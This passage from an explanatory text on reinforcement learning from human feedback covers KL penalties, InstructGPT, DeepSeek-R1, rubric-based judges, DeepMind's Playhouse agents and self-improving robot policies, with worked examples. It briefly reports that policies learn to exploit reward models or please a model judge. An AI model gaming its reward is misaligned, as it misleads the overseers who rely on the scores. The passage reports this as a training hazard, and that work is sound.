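Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into $J$, the clone's probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is β times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is optimal.

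Suppose the clone gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.9 and B gets 0.1 × e² = 0.74, so the best policy gives B with probability 0.74/1.64, or 45%. With β = 0.5, B's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46 and its probability to 86%.

Always answering B would get the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the clone is log 10, or 2.30. With β = 1, its total is −0.30, compared with 0.20 for the unchanged clone and 0.49 for the policy that answers B 45% of the time.

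If the clone gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero, however high the answer's reward. Wagenmaker and colleagues found the same limit for clones that copy too narrowly. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward doesn't matter here. Researchers later rearranged the formula to train on preferences without a separate reward model.

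In practice β is much smaller than in the example. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, which would multiply the odds of B by e⁴⁰ and leave A with practically no chance. The penalty still matters because it adds up over the dozens of tokens in a summary. If the policy always writes a token that the clone gave a probability of 1%, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23 points. Forty such tokens lower it by more than 9 points, so nonsense would need an extremely high score to be worth writing.

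The larger policy ended training at a KL divergence of about 14 from its clone, so a typical summary was about a million times as probable under the policy as under the clone. Spread over 40 tokens, this is a factor of about 1.4 per token.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often continued an instruction instead of following it. When a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with more ideas for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the summarisation method to this problem and called the result InstructGPT. Instead of one narrow task, it used the requests that OpenAI's customers typed into a test page, most of which were to write something or to brainstorm.

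About 40 contractors supplied the human data, which had three parts:

- **Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote answers to about 12,700 prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. GPT-3 trained on these answers to produce the clone.
- **Rankings.** For about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this is a much faster way to collect comparisons than one pair at a time.
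- **Prompts alone.** About 31,000 customer prompts, with no human labels, served for the reinforcement learning.

Pairs from the same ranking share answers, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on each answer several times and overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing each ranking as one unit fixed this. The researchers used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to score policies of every size, because training was sometimes unstable with a 175-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller model predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied its training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time.

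The researchers then trained the policy with PPO on 256,000 answers, with β = 0.02. They also tried other values of β, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

Contractors judged the answers of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, on prompts from customers who had supplied no training data:

| InstructGPT compared with | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 as released | 85% |
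| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt containing examples | 71% |
| The clone | 73% |

The 85% includes the effect of both stages, and only the 73% measures what reinforcement learning added to cloning. The paper's best-known result, that a version with 1.3 billion parameters beat a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, also compares a model that went through both stages with one that went through neither. If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly for these judgements, win rates of 85% against GPT-3 and 73% against the clone would imply that the clone beats GPT-3 about 67% of the time. On the formula's scale, cloning supplied roughly two fifths of the total gain. This is only a rough estimate. The same arithmetic would put the carefully prompted GPT-3 level with or slightly ahead of the clone, yet the contractors ranked it below the clone in other comparisons.

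Reinforcement learning started from a different clone than the one in this test. The test clone had gone through the demonstrations 16 times, while the starting policy had gone through them twice, with some ordinary internet text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues picked the test clone because the reward model scored it highest, so it was probably a fair comparison. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, but people still preferred its answers after more passes, so accuracy at copying is evidently a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

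The source of the demonstrations also made a large difference. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks. Each of the two resulting clones won fewer than a third of its comparisons with the clone trained on the contractors' answers. The public collections consist mostly of tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification, and customers rarely wanted such tasks.

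On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, almost all of the improvement came from the second stage. GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, the clone 27% and InstructGPT 69%. But the gain depended on the prompt. With an added instruction to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain, InstructGPT's figure fell to 32%, because many of its true answers were no longer informative.

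### Losses on other tasks

Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at some things it could already do. Ouyang and colleagues call this an *alignment tax*. Their remedy was to keep training on GPT-3's original internet text at the same time, by adding a third term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

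The new term, weighted by γ = 27.8, rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Clone | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
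| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in the text recovered most of the loss and barely affected the contractors' preferences, but it doubled the training time. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. When the researchers raised β to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model, the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not disappear, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the answers the policy writes to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly protect what the model knows about other kinds of text.

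The reward model also passed on the contractors' preferences. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one doesn't know. They had also told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and the resulting model gave tips on stealing from a grocery store. For the final evaluation, they changed the standard and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

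The second stage used about 12 times as much computation as cloning, but less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining.

### Verifiable rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls cloning followed by reinforcement learning "widely adopted." But DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using reinforcement learning with no cloning stage and no reward model.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. For mathematics, an automatic checker compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it compiled the model's program and ran it on test cases. A second rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards here because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model to keep up takes a lot of computation.

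The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), also doesn't use a value function. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

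R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write much longer answers, checking its work and trying other approaches. DeepSeek argues that cloning can hinder this, because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and the false starts.

R1-Zero's success is consistent with the AlphaStar result, where reinforcement learning without human data got almost nowhere. R1-Zero had already learned from human text in pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next word with the same loss as behavioural cloning. DeepSeek's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. If all problems were equally hard, a model that started out getting 15.6% of them right would solve a given problem at least once in 16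 attempts about 93% of the time. It therefore gets useful feedback from the start, unlike a StarCraft player making random moves.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to read, as it mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and it was weak at writing and general questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back cloning and also learned rewards:

| Version | Training stage that produced it | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces programming rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
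|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only, with rule-based rewards | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Cloning on thousands of readable worked solutions | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards and a bonus for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Cloning on selected model outputs and general writing | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
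| R1 | Reinforcement learning, with rule-based and learned rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The last two columns measure how well the model handles open-ended requests. Most of the improvement there came in the first cloning stage and the final stage with learned rewards. In mathematics, the final stage added less than two points.

DeepSeek used two reward models in that stage. It trained one, for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the overall lengths of winning and losing answers, to avoid the bias towards length that Stiennon and colleagues had found. It trained the other reward model to separate safe from unsafe answers, using 106,000 labelled examples.

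It is unclear how much of the final gain came from the learned rewards, because the last stage also used rule-based rewards and DeepSeek did not report a version without the learned ones. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard also use a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. R1 may therefore have partly learned to write answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

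DeepSeek used learned rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the last stage, because longer training with them risked teaching the model to exploit the reward model. The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and its reference policy was replaced with the current policy every 400 steps. InstructGPT's penalty kept the policy close to a fixed clone, while DeepSeek's only limits how fast the policy changes. This is easier to justify with a rule-based reward, since a correct answer is still correct however far the policy has moved from its starting point.

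### Rubrics and model judges

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. In 2025 and 2026 many researchers turned to *rubrics* for these requests. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model checks the answer against each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, but one that depends heavily on the quality of the model that judges the answers. The paper argues that training is robust to errors in the reward.

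In *RubricHub* (2026), each criterion gets a 1 if the answer meets it and a 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted average. Suppose a medical answer should tell the user to see a doctor urgently (weight 3), explain the likely cause (weight 2) and stay under 200 words (weight 1). An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67. A program can count the words, and a language model judges the other two criteria. Such rewards are therefore partly verifiable and partly learned. Compared with a reward model that outputs a single number, they make it easier to see why an answer scored badly.

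The judge can still be wrong, and often it isn't people who check it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains judges with 1.7 billion parameters on yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and then measures their accuracy against GPT-4o. A high score shows that a small judge matches GPT-4o's verdicts closely, but if GPT-4o consistently misreads a criterion, the small judge will too.

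*Rubricon* (2026) uses a more independent check. It trains a 9-billion-parameter model on automatically written rubrics for health questions, then scores the model's answers to 500 other questions with rubrics written by experts. The results support training on automatic rubrics, although the final measure is still a rubric score.

Rubric training can be very cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), a Google model marked a small model's answers to about 320 prompts, using about seven expert-written criteria for each prompt, and the judging cost about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The final result comes from the best of ten checkpoints on a separate set of prompts, so it is probably a little too high.

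Cloning still usually comes first, but the demonstrator is now often another model. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) starts by cloning 40,000 outputs from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, half of them solutions to mathematics problems and half examples of working with rubrics. It then applies reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. *RubricHub* has several models answer each question, uses a rubric to select good answers for cloning, and then uses the same rubric as the reward for reinforcement learning. *Autorubric* and *Rubricon* start from released models that had already been through their developers' training.

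These experiments use models far smaller than R1, and the leading laboratories may combine the methods differently. For tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek relied on human-written demonstrations and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

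## Agents in a simulated house: marks of progress and regress

A judge can compare two answers that a language model gives to the same prompt. Such comparisons are much harder to arrange when a person gives instructions to a character in a virtual house, because no two sessions go the same way. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team worked on such characters, which it calls agents, from 2020 to 2022. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) first trained an agent to imitate recorded players, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They learned the reward from recordings in which people had marked where an agent made progress or went wrong.

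### Cloning one of two players

The team built a video-game house, the Playhouse, whose rooms, furniture and toys change from one episode to the next. Two players each control an avatar that can walk around, carry things and type messages. One player, the *setter*, thinks up tasks and questions, and the other, the *solver*, carries out the tasks and answers the questions. Setters often worked from a prompt. For example, one setter who was told to ask whether an object existed asked whether there was a blue duck in a room without furniture. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes 2.94 years of such play between people, in five-minute episodes with about four instructions each.

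The clone learned to imitate the solver. About four times a second, it received an image and the setter's latest message. After each image, it chose a sequence of eight movement commands and sometimes something to say. It also trained to tell whether an image and a message came from the same episode. Choosing commands in sequences and training on this extra task both improved its performance.

An earlier version, described in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), had already included a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which another trained agent took the place of the human partner. A reward model trained only on the demonstrations guided this stage (DeepMind, 2020). In 2021 the team simplified the training and left rewards for later.

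Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning*, report that the 2021 clone succeeded in just over 70% of its live interactions with people. This was 75% of the rate that people reached as solvers. (The abstract of the paper gives 75% as the success rate itself, which seems to be a slip.)

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) notes that the recorded players were idle about 69% of the time, and that the cloning loss gives each idle moment the same weight as a grasp.

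### Comparing two moments of the same episode

Next, people set tasks for the clone as they had for human solvers. In some sessions a second person watched from the clone's viewpoint, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back. Annotators then reviewed some recordings of these sessions and of sessions between two people, and clicked wherever the solver had moved closer to its goal or made a clear mistake.

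If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or walking into the bedroom deserved a positive mark, while wandering into a different room or knocking over other objects deserved a negative one. In conversations, annotators marked each of the solver's messages by whether it was correct and relevant. They placed about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The episodes amount to roughly three and a half years of play, and most had only one annotator.

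Asking annotators to choose between whole episodes would probably have worked badly. It would be hard to say, for example, whether an episode of a solver stacking books in the living room is better than one of a solver answering questions about the fruit in the pantry. The team could have restarted the same house and asked a person to repeat the session, but long sessions diverge even from identical starting points. On a real robot, somebody would also have to put every object back. Ibarz and colleagues avoided much of this problem in Atari because their clips lasted less than two seconds.

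The *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model* compares two moments of one episode instead. It treats a positive mark as a preference for the situation after the mark over the situation before it, and a negative mark as the reverse. Write $x_{\le t}$ for everything the solver has seen and read up to time $t$. The reward model gives this history a score $U(x_{\le t})$, its *utility*. For an earlier moment $t_1$ and a later moment $t_2$, the loss is

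$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})\big) & \text{if all marks in between are positive} \\[4pt] -\log \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_1}) - U(x_{\le t_2})\big) & \text{if all marks in between are negative} \\[4pt] C\,\big(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})\big)^2 & \text{if there are no marks in between} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley–Terry formula, and $C$ is a weight that the researchers choose. Suppose the solver picks up the right tissue roll, an annotator marks this as progress, and the utility rises by 0.5. The model assigns a 62% probability to the later moment being preferred, and the loss is 0.47. If the utility had dropped by 0.5, the loss would have been 0.97. The last line of the loss keeps the utility flat through stretches that nobody marked.

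The loss skips any pair of moments with marks of both progress and regress between them. If the solver grabs the wrong book and then the right one, no comparison shows whether the whole stretch was an improvement. The reward model has to infer this from the separate steps, and the annotators never had to judge how much a mistake matters compared with a success.

### From utility to reward

The reward for each step is the change in utility:

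$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

Over an episode these rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry score cancels out. If dropping a cup lowers the utility by as much as picking it up raised it, an agent that picks up the cup, drops it and picks it up again gains no more than one that picks it up once. This offers some protection against agents that collect the same reward repeatedly, but because the utility depends on the whole history, a flawed model could still add more for each pick-up than it subtracts for each drop.

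The researchers discounted later rewards with γ = 0.96, so a reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. If each step corresponds to one image, 17 steps take between four and five seconds. The recorded players took 39 seconds per instruction on average, and a reward that far away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. The agent can therefore learn long tasks only if the reward model assigns rewards along the way, which depends on annotators having marked the intermediate steps of the task.

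The reward model had the same design as the agent and started from the clone's parameters. While training it, the researchers continued to train it on imitation and on the side task of matching images to messages. They also created artificial mistakes for about a third of the episodes by replacing the instruction with one from a different episode, or the solver's words with words from elsewhere, so that the behaviour no longer fitted the request.

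In one example, a person asked for a row of yellow fruit. The reward was positive when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and negative when it grabbed a red one. When the researchers replaced correct answers to a question with wrong ones, the reward turned negative, though less so for plausible wrong answers than for incoherent ones. We can't tell from these examples how often the model predicts a mark correctly.

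The researchers also tried a reward model that predicted the marks directly, estimating the probability that an annotator would place a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark at each moment. Reinforcement learning with this model still improved on the clone, but did significantly worse than reinforcement learning with the utility model.

Both models learned language mainly from the Playhouse, which probably limits how well they handle new words and objects. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) supports this suspicion. It describes a success detector built on Flamingo, a DeepMind model pretrained on large amounts of images and text. In a simulated household, the detector did better than purpose-built reward models when the language or the scene's appearance was unfamiliar.

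### Practising with a recorded setter

Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than people could supervise live. The program therefore picks a recorded episode, rebuilds the house as it was and replays the human setter's actions step by step, while the agent acts freely as the solver.

The recorded setter cannot react. If the agent asks whether to use the white ball or the red one, it gets no answer unless the recording has one at the right moment. The human setters watched the solver to decide when to give the next instruction, but in the replay the instruction comes at its recorded time even if the agent is still busy. Annotators also gave positive marks to relevant questions, so the reward model may encourage the agent to ask questions that the recorded setter cannot answer.

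To get around this, the team also trained a setter agent to imitate the people who had given instructions, then froze it and let the solver practise with it. Solvers trained this way did as well as those trained with replayed setters in live tests and on an easier set of recorded scenarios. They did significantly worse on a difficult set, possibly because the setter agent did not produce enough difficult tasks.

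*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a later agent for virtual worlds that practises without recorded instructions. Google's general-purpose model Gemini suggests tasks that look achievable from the current situation and adjusts them as the agent acts. Gemini also scores the attempts, so it replaces both the setter and the annotators.

### Keeping the cloning loss on

The second stage started from the clone's parameters and kept training on demonstrations throughout. Half of each training batch came from practice with the replayed setter. The other half came from recordings of two people, and the cloning loss applied to this half. The main parts of the combined loss were

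$$L = L_{\text{clone}}^{\text{move}} + 5\,L_{\text{clone}}^{\text{speech}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{move}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{speech}} + 0.001\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{when to speak}}$$

plus terms for the value function and the image-and-message side task. $L_{\text{RL}}$ stands for the policy-gradient loss.

Like the margin loss in the Atari work, the cloning loss ties the agent to human behaviour only in situations that people reached, whereas a KL penalty applies in situations that the agent reaches itself. The Playhouse researchers used both, but found that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed the KL penalty. They do not report a run without the cloning loss, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

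### Scripted tasks

The easiest tests to run were six scripted tasks: going somewhere, lifting an object, positioning an object next to another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. A program wrote each instruction from a template and checked the result. The agent never received the results of these checks as rewards.

On the positioning task, the clone stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. Adding reinforcement learning to the same clone roughly doubled its success rate, so longer training does not explain the gain. The agent trained with reinforcement learning also did better than the clone on the other five tasks. On all six, it beat a clone with 165 million parameters, although it had only 71 million.

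Scripted checks are a poor guide to how an agent does with people, though. A programmer has to decide how high an object must rise to count as lifted, and there is no simple check for an answer to "what are you looking at right now". *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compared several measures across the team's earlier agents. The ranking by live interaction had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by scripted tasks and only 0.46 with the ranking by cloning loss on held-out data.

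The researchers also trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the six scripted tasks, using the programmed checks as the reward. It did well on those tasks but scored poorly on requests that people had made up. The programmed rewards were exact for the six tasks but covered too little of what people ask for. The learned reward was less exact, but it produced a more useful agent because annotators had judged thousands of different requests.

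### Recorded scenarios

The team's own test suite uses real requests but is easier to control than a live session. It replays the beginning of a recorded episode and forces the agent to repeat the original solver's actions up to a set point, after which the agent chooses its own. Annotators later watch the recording and mark the attempt as a success or a failure. In the team's earlier comparison, the suite's ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from live sessions, and testing an agent took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing did.

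For the 2022 agent, the team collected 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to give the agent difficult requests, such as "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom". Each agent attempted each scenario ten times. The agent trained by reinforcement learning scored significantly higher than the clone, again beat the clone with 165 million parameters, and finished faster.

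The setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the suite cannot test conversation or handing an object to someone. The replayed practice has much the same limitation, and an agent that became bad at conversation during practice might still do well on the suite.

### Live interaction

People also played with the agents live in five-minute episodes, gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The agent trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 89% of the time. The 2022 paper gives this as 92% of the human rate in one place and 93% in another, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent's success rate was close to that of people, but it failed about three times as often as they did.

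The paper plots the clone's live success rate without stating the number. The smaller clone of 2021 succeeded just over 70% of the time in a similar test. If the 2022 clone did about as well, reinforcement learning added almost 20 percentage points and removed more than half of the failures. But the 2022 clone was somewhat larger, and larger clones generally did better, so the true gain may be smaller.

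Live scores may also be biased in the opposite direction. The team had noticed that people give slightly easier instructions to less competent agents, so the clone may have faced easier tasks than the agent it was compared with. The gap in success rates would then understate the improvement.

The main agent trained against a fixed reward model, an arrangement that had failed in some of the Atari games. In the simulated house, the predicted reward rose steadily during training, and people's judgments of the finished agent also improved. The reward rose on episodes the agent had not trained on too, so it had not simply memorised particular instructions. The cloning loss may have helped keep the agent's behaviour within the range the reward model could score reliably, though nobody tested this directly.

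### Two rounds of tower building

The researchers expected a reward model to be reliable only for behaviour similar to what annotators had seen. As the agent improves, it needs new marks on its new behaviour. They tested this cycle on one kind of task, building towers:

1. People asked the clone to build towers of various objects in various places, in 55,000 episodes. Annotators marked the recordings, the researchers trained a reward model on the marks, and the clone practised against it.
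2. People played another 66,000 episodes with the improved agent. Annotators marked these too, and the researchers updated the reward model with both sets of marks. They then trained a new agent, starting again from the original clone.

The researchers measured success on a separate set of recorded tower-building scenarios. DeepMind gives the success rates:

| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Clone | 28% |
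| After the first round | 57% |
| After the second round | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The final agent did better than the average person in this test, but the average person's 61% is a low standard for stacking objects. On the team's original test suite, the average annotator scored about 73%, while expert players came close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures and found that in 25 the player had not tried to do the task, while 41 were due to marking errors, overly strict judging or ambiguity. The tower result therefore shows that the agent outperformed paid players of mixed skill and attention, but it would probably have lost to practised players who were trying hard.

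The improvement from 57% to 72% is consistent with the idea that marks need to be updated as the agent changes, but it may also come from the second round having more than doubled the amount of data. To find out which mattered, the team would have had to collect another 66,000 episodes with the original clone and train on those instead.

At five minutes per episode, the two rounds took over a year of recorded play for one kind of task. Demonstrations can take much less time. In 2021, Abramson and colleagues found that an existing clone could learn the new command "to clear", which means removing everything from a surface, from about one hour of human examples. Clearing a table is easier than building a tower of particular objects, so we can't compare the hours directly. Still, it would have been useful to know how the clone did after a few hundred hours of good tower-building demonstrations.

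### Extra labels and uneven gains

Neither a larger network nor longer training gave the clone the improvement seen in the main result. But the second stage also used 5.1 million human judgments that the clone was not trained on. As with the summaries, a fairer baseline would have been a clone trained on extra demonstrations that took as much human time to collect as the judgments did.

Some suitable demonstrations already existed. When a second person took over from a failing clone, the recording showed how to recover from the kind of mistake the clone tended to make, similar to the expert corrections in DAgger. The researchers trained the reward model on marks from these sessions, but they trained the clone on sessions between two people. A clone trained on the corrections would have been a stronger baseline, perhaps much stronger.

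Reinforcement learning also helped considerably more with moving and handling objects than with answering questions. The researchers do not settle on a reason. One possible cause is that the loss gave reinforcement learning 25 times as much weight, relative to cloning, for movement as for speech. Questions may also leave less to learn from trial and error. An earlier clone that could not see did reasonably well on them, because many have only a few possible answers and some answers are more common than others. The reward model may also have trouble telling a lucky guess from an answer based on what the agent saw.

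The marks may favour short-sighted behaviour, because annotators judged what had just happened and the loss weights every mark equally. If the ball a person wants is at the bottom of a full toy box, the agent has to take out several other toys first, and each removal could look like picking up the wrong object. The researchers warn that an agent trained this way may avoid a step that annotators have often marked as a mistake, even when the task can't be done without it. Judgments of longer stretches would help, but each annotator would produce far fewer per hour.

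## Robots that score their own progress: predicted time to the goal as reward

In the Playhouse, annotators placed 5.1 million marks to teach a reward model when an agent was getting closer to its goal. Recordings of successful demonstrations already contain rougher information about progress, because they show how many steps the demonstrator still needed at each moment. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a robot's policy both to copy the demonstrator and to predict this number. In the second stage, the robot received a reward whenever the predicted number fell. The method used no preference comparisons or progress marks.

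### One model, two predictions

The policy started as PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on images and text from the web. Following RT-2, an earlier robot policy, the researchers encoded motor commands as tokens, so the model outputs movements the same way it outputs words. An image-and-text model adapted this way is called a *vision-language-action model*.

In the first stage, the model trained on two losses:

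$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a_t \mid o_t, g)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(t'-t \mid o_t, g)\big]$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action, and $g$ is a goal the demonstrator reached at a later step $t'$. The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The second applies the same loss to the number of steps left. If the demonstrator pushed a block into place 12 steps later, training makes the model more likely to predict 12.

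The model gives a probability to each possible number of steps to the goal, and $d(o,g)$ is the average of this distribution. In a simulated task where a robot inserts a peg into a socket, the distribution had one narrow peak just before the peg went in. When the robot let go too early, the distribution spread into several peaks, corresponding to recoveries that ranged from quick to long.

The second stage uses $d$ for both the reward and the success detector:

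$$r_t = d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g), \qquad \text{success if } d(o_t,g) \le s$$

where $s$ is a very small number of steps. If the estimate falls from 20 steps to 18, the robot gets a reward of 2. If it drops the peg and the estimate jumps from 5 to 30, the reward is −25. The researchers found this success test much more reliable than training the model to classify success directly.

A frozen copy of the first-stage model scores the attempts of a second copy, which is being trained. An attempt ends when the frozen model detects success, when time runs out, or when an operator stops it. The training program then applies the policy gradient with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and returns in place of advantages. After 16 updates, it discards the data and collects new attempts. It uses no KL penalty and no further training on demonstrations.

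### The demonstrator's value function

The frozen model estimates how long the demonstrator would need from a given situation, which may differ from how long the robot would need. Suppose every step costs 1 until the task is done. The demonstrator's expected return, without discounting, is then minus the expected number of remaining steps. Writing μ for the demonstrator's policy, its value function is

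$$V^\mu(o,g) = -\,d(o,g)$$

The reward is therefore the increase in the demonstrator's value from one step to the next. Write $V_t$ for this value at step $t$. Adding and subtracting $\gamma V_{t+1}$ splits the reward into two parts:

$$r_t = V_{t+1} - V_t = (1-\gamma)\,V_{t+1} + \big[\gamma V_{t+1} - V_t\big]$$

The first part is the core reward, and the part in square brackets is a *shaping term*.

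Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a shaping term of this form does not change which policy is best. When we add up the discounted shaping terms over a rollout, the intermediate values cancel. If the rollout ends at the goal, where the value is zero, only the value of the starting situation remains, and the policy can't change that. The shaping term therefore gives the robot immediate feedback without changing the task defined by the core reward.

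With γ = 0.9, the core reward at each step is minus one tenth of the time the demonstrator would still need to finish. The robot can increase its total reward by finishing sooner. It can also do so by staying in situations from which the demonstrator would finish quickly and avoiding those where the demonstrator tended to struggle. Ghasemipour and colleagues rely on this effect, instead of a KL penalty, to keep the robot close to the demonstrated behaviour.

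Suppose the estimate is 10 steps, one push brings it down to 5, and a second push finishes the task. The discounted return is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. If the robot instead keeps approaching and backing away, its rewards alternate between +5 and −5, and its discounted return is only 2.6.

The same algebra explains why the researchers could leave out a trained value function. The return from any moment already has the demonstrator's value at that moment subtracted from it, so it measures improvement from that point. The subtraction makes the policy gradient less noisy.

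In a toy example, a program demonstrated how to move a point to a target but visited five unnecessary waypoints. The clone copied the detours, and practice soon brought it close to the best possible route. The reward can protect a robot, but it can also discourage the robot from taking a shortcut that it could learn to use well. This happens when the demonstrator was bad at using the shortcut, because the predicted time to the goal then stays high along it.

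The argument also assumes that $d$ is the demonstrator's true average. In situations that no demonstration covers, $d$ is an extrapolation, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that it will be high there.

### Pushing blocks

The main tests used LanguageTable, where a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table in response to instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". The simulated version comes with 181,020 human demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained separate clones on 10%, 20% and 80% of them. The robots then practised only instructions to move one block to another, which make up about half of the data.

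The table includes two further experiments, described below. It counts practice episodes as a share of all the block-to-block demonstrations in the full collection.

| Task | Demonstrations used | Success before practice | Success after practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks | 10% of the simulated collection | 45% | 75% | 1% |
| Real blocks | 20% or 80% of the real collection | 62–63% | 87–88% | about 3% |
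| Simulated blocks | 80% of the real collection | 22% | 59% | 3% |
| Real banana | None with a banana | 63% | 85% | 8 hours on two robots |

In the simulator, a clone trained on eight times as many demonstrations reached only 60%. The researchers estimate from the instructions that block-to-block tasks make up 47% of the episodes. If so, about 850 practice episodes improved the policy more than about 60,000 extra demonstrations of the same kind of task. Practice raised the success rate by at least half at every dataset size, and the results varied little between random seeds.

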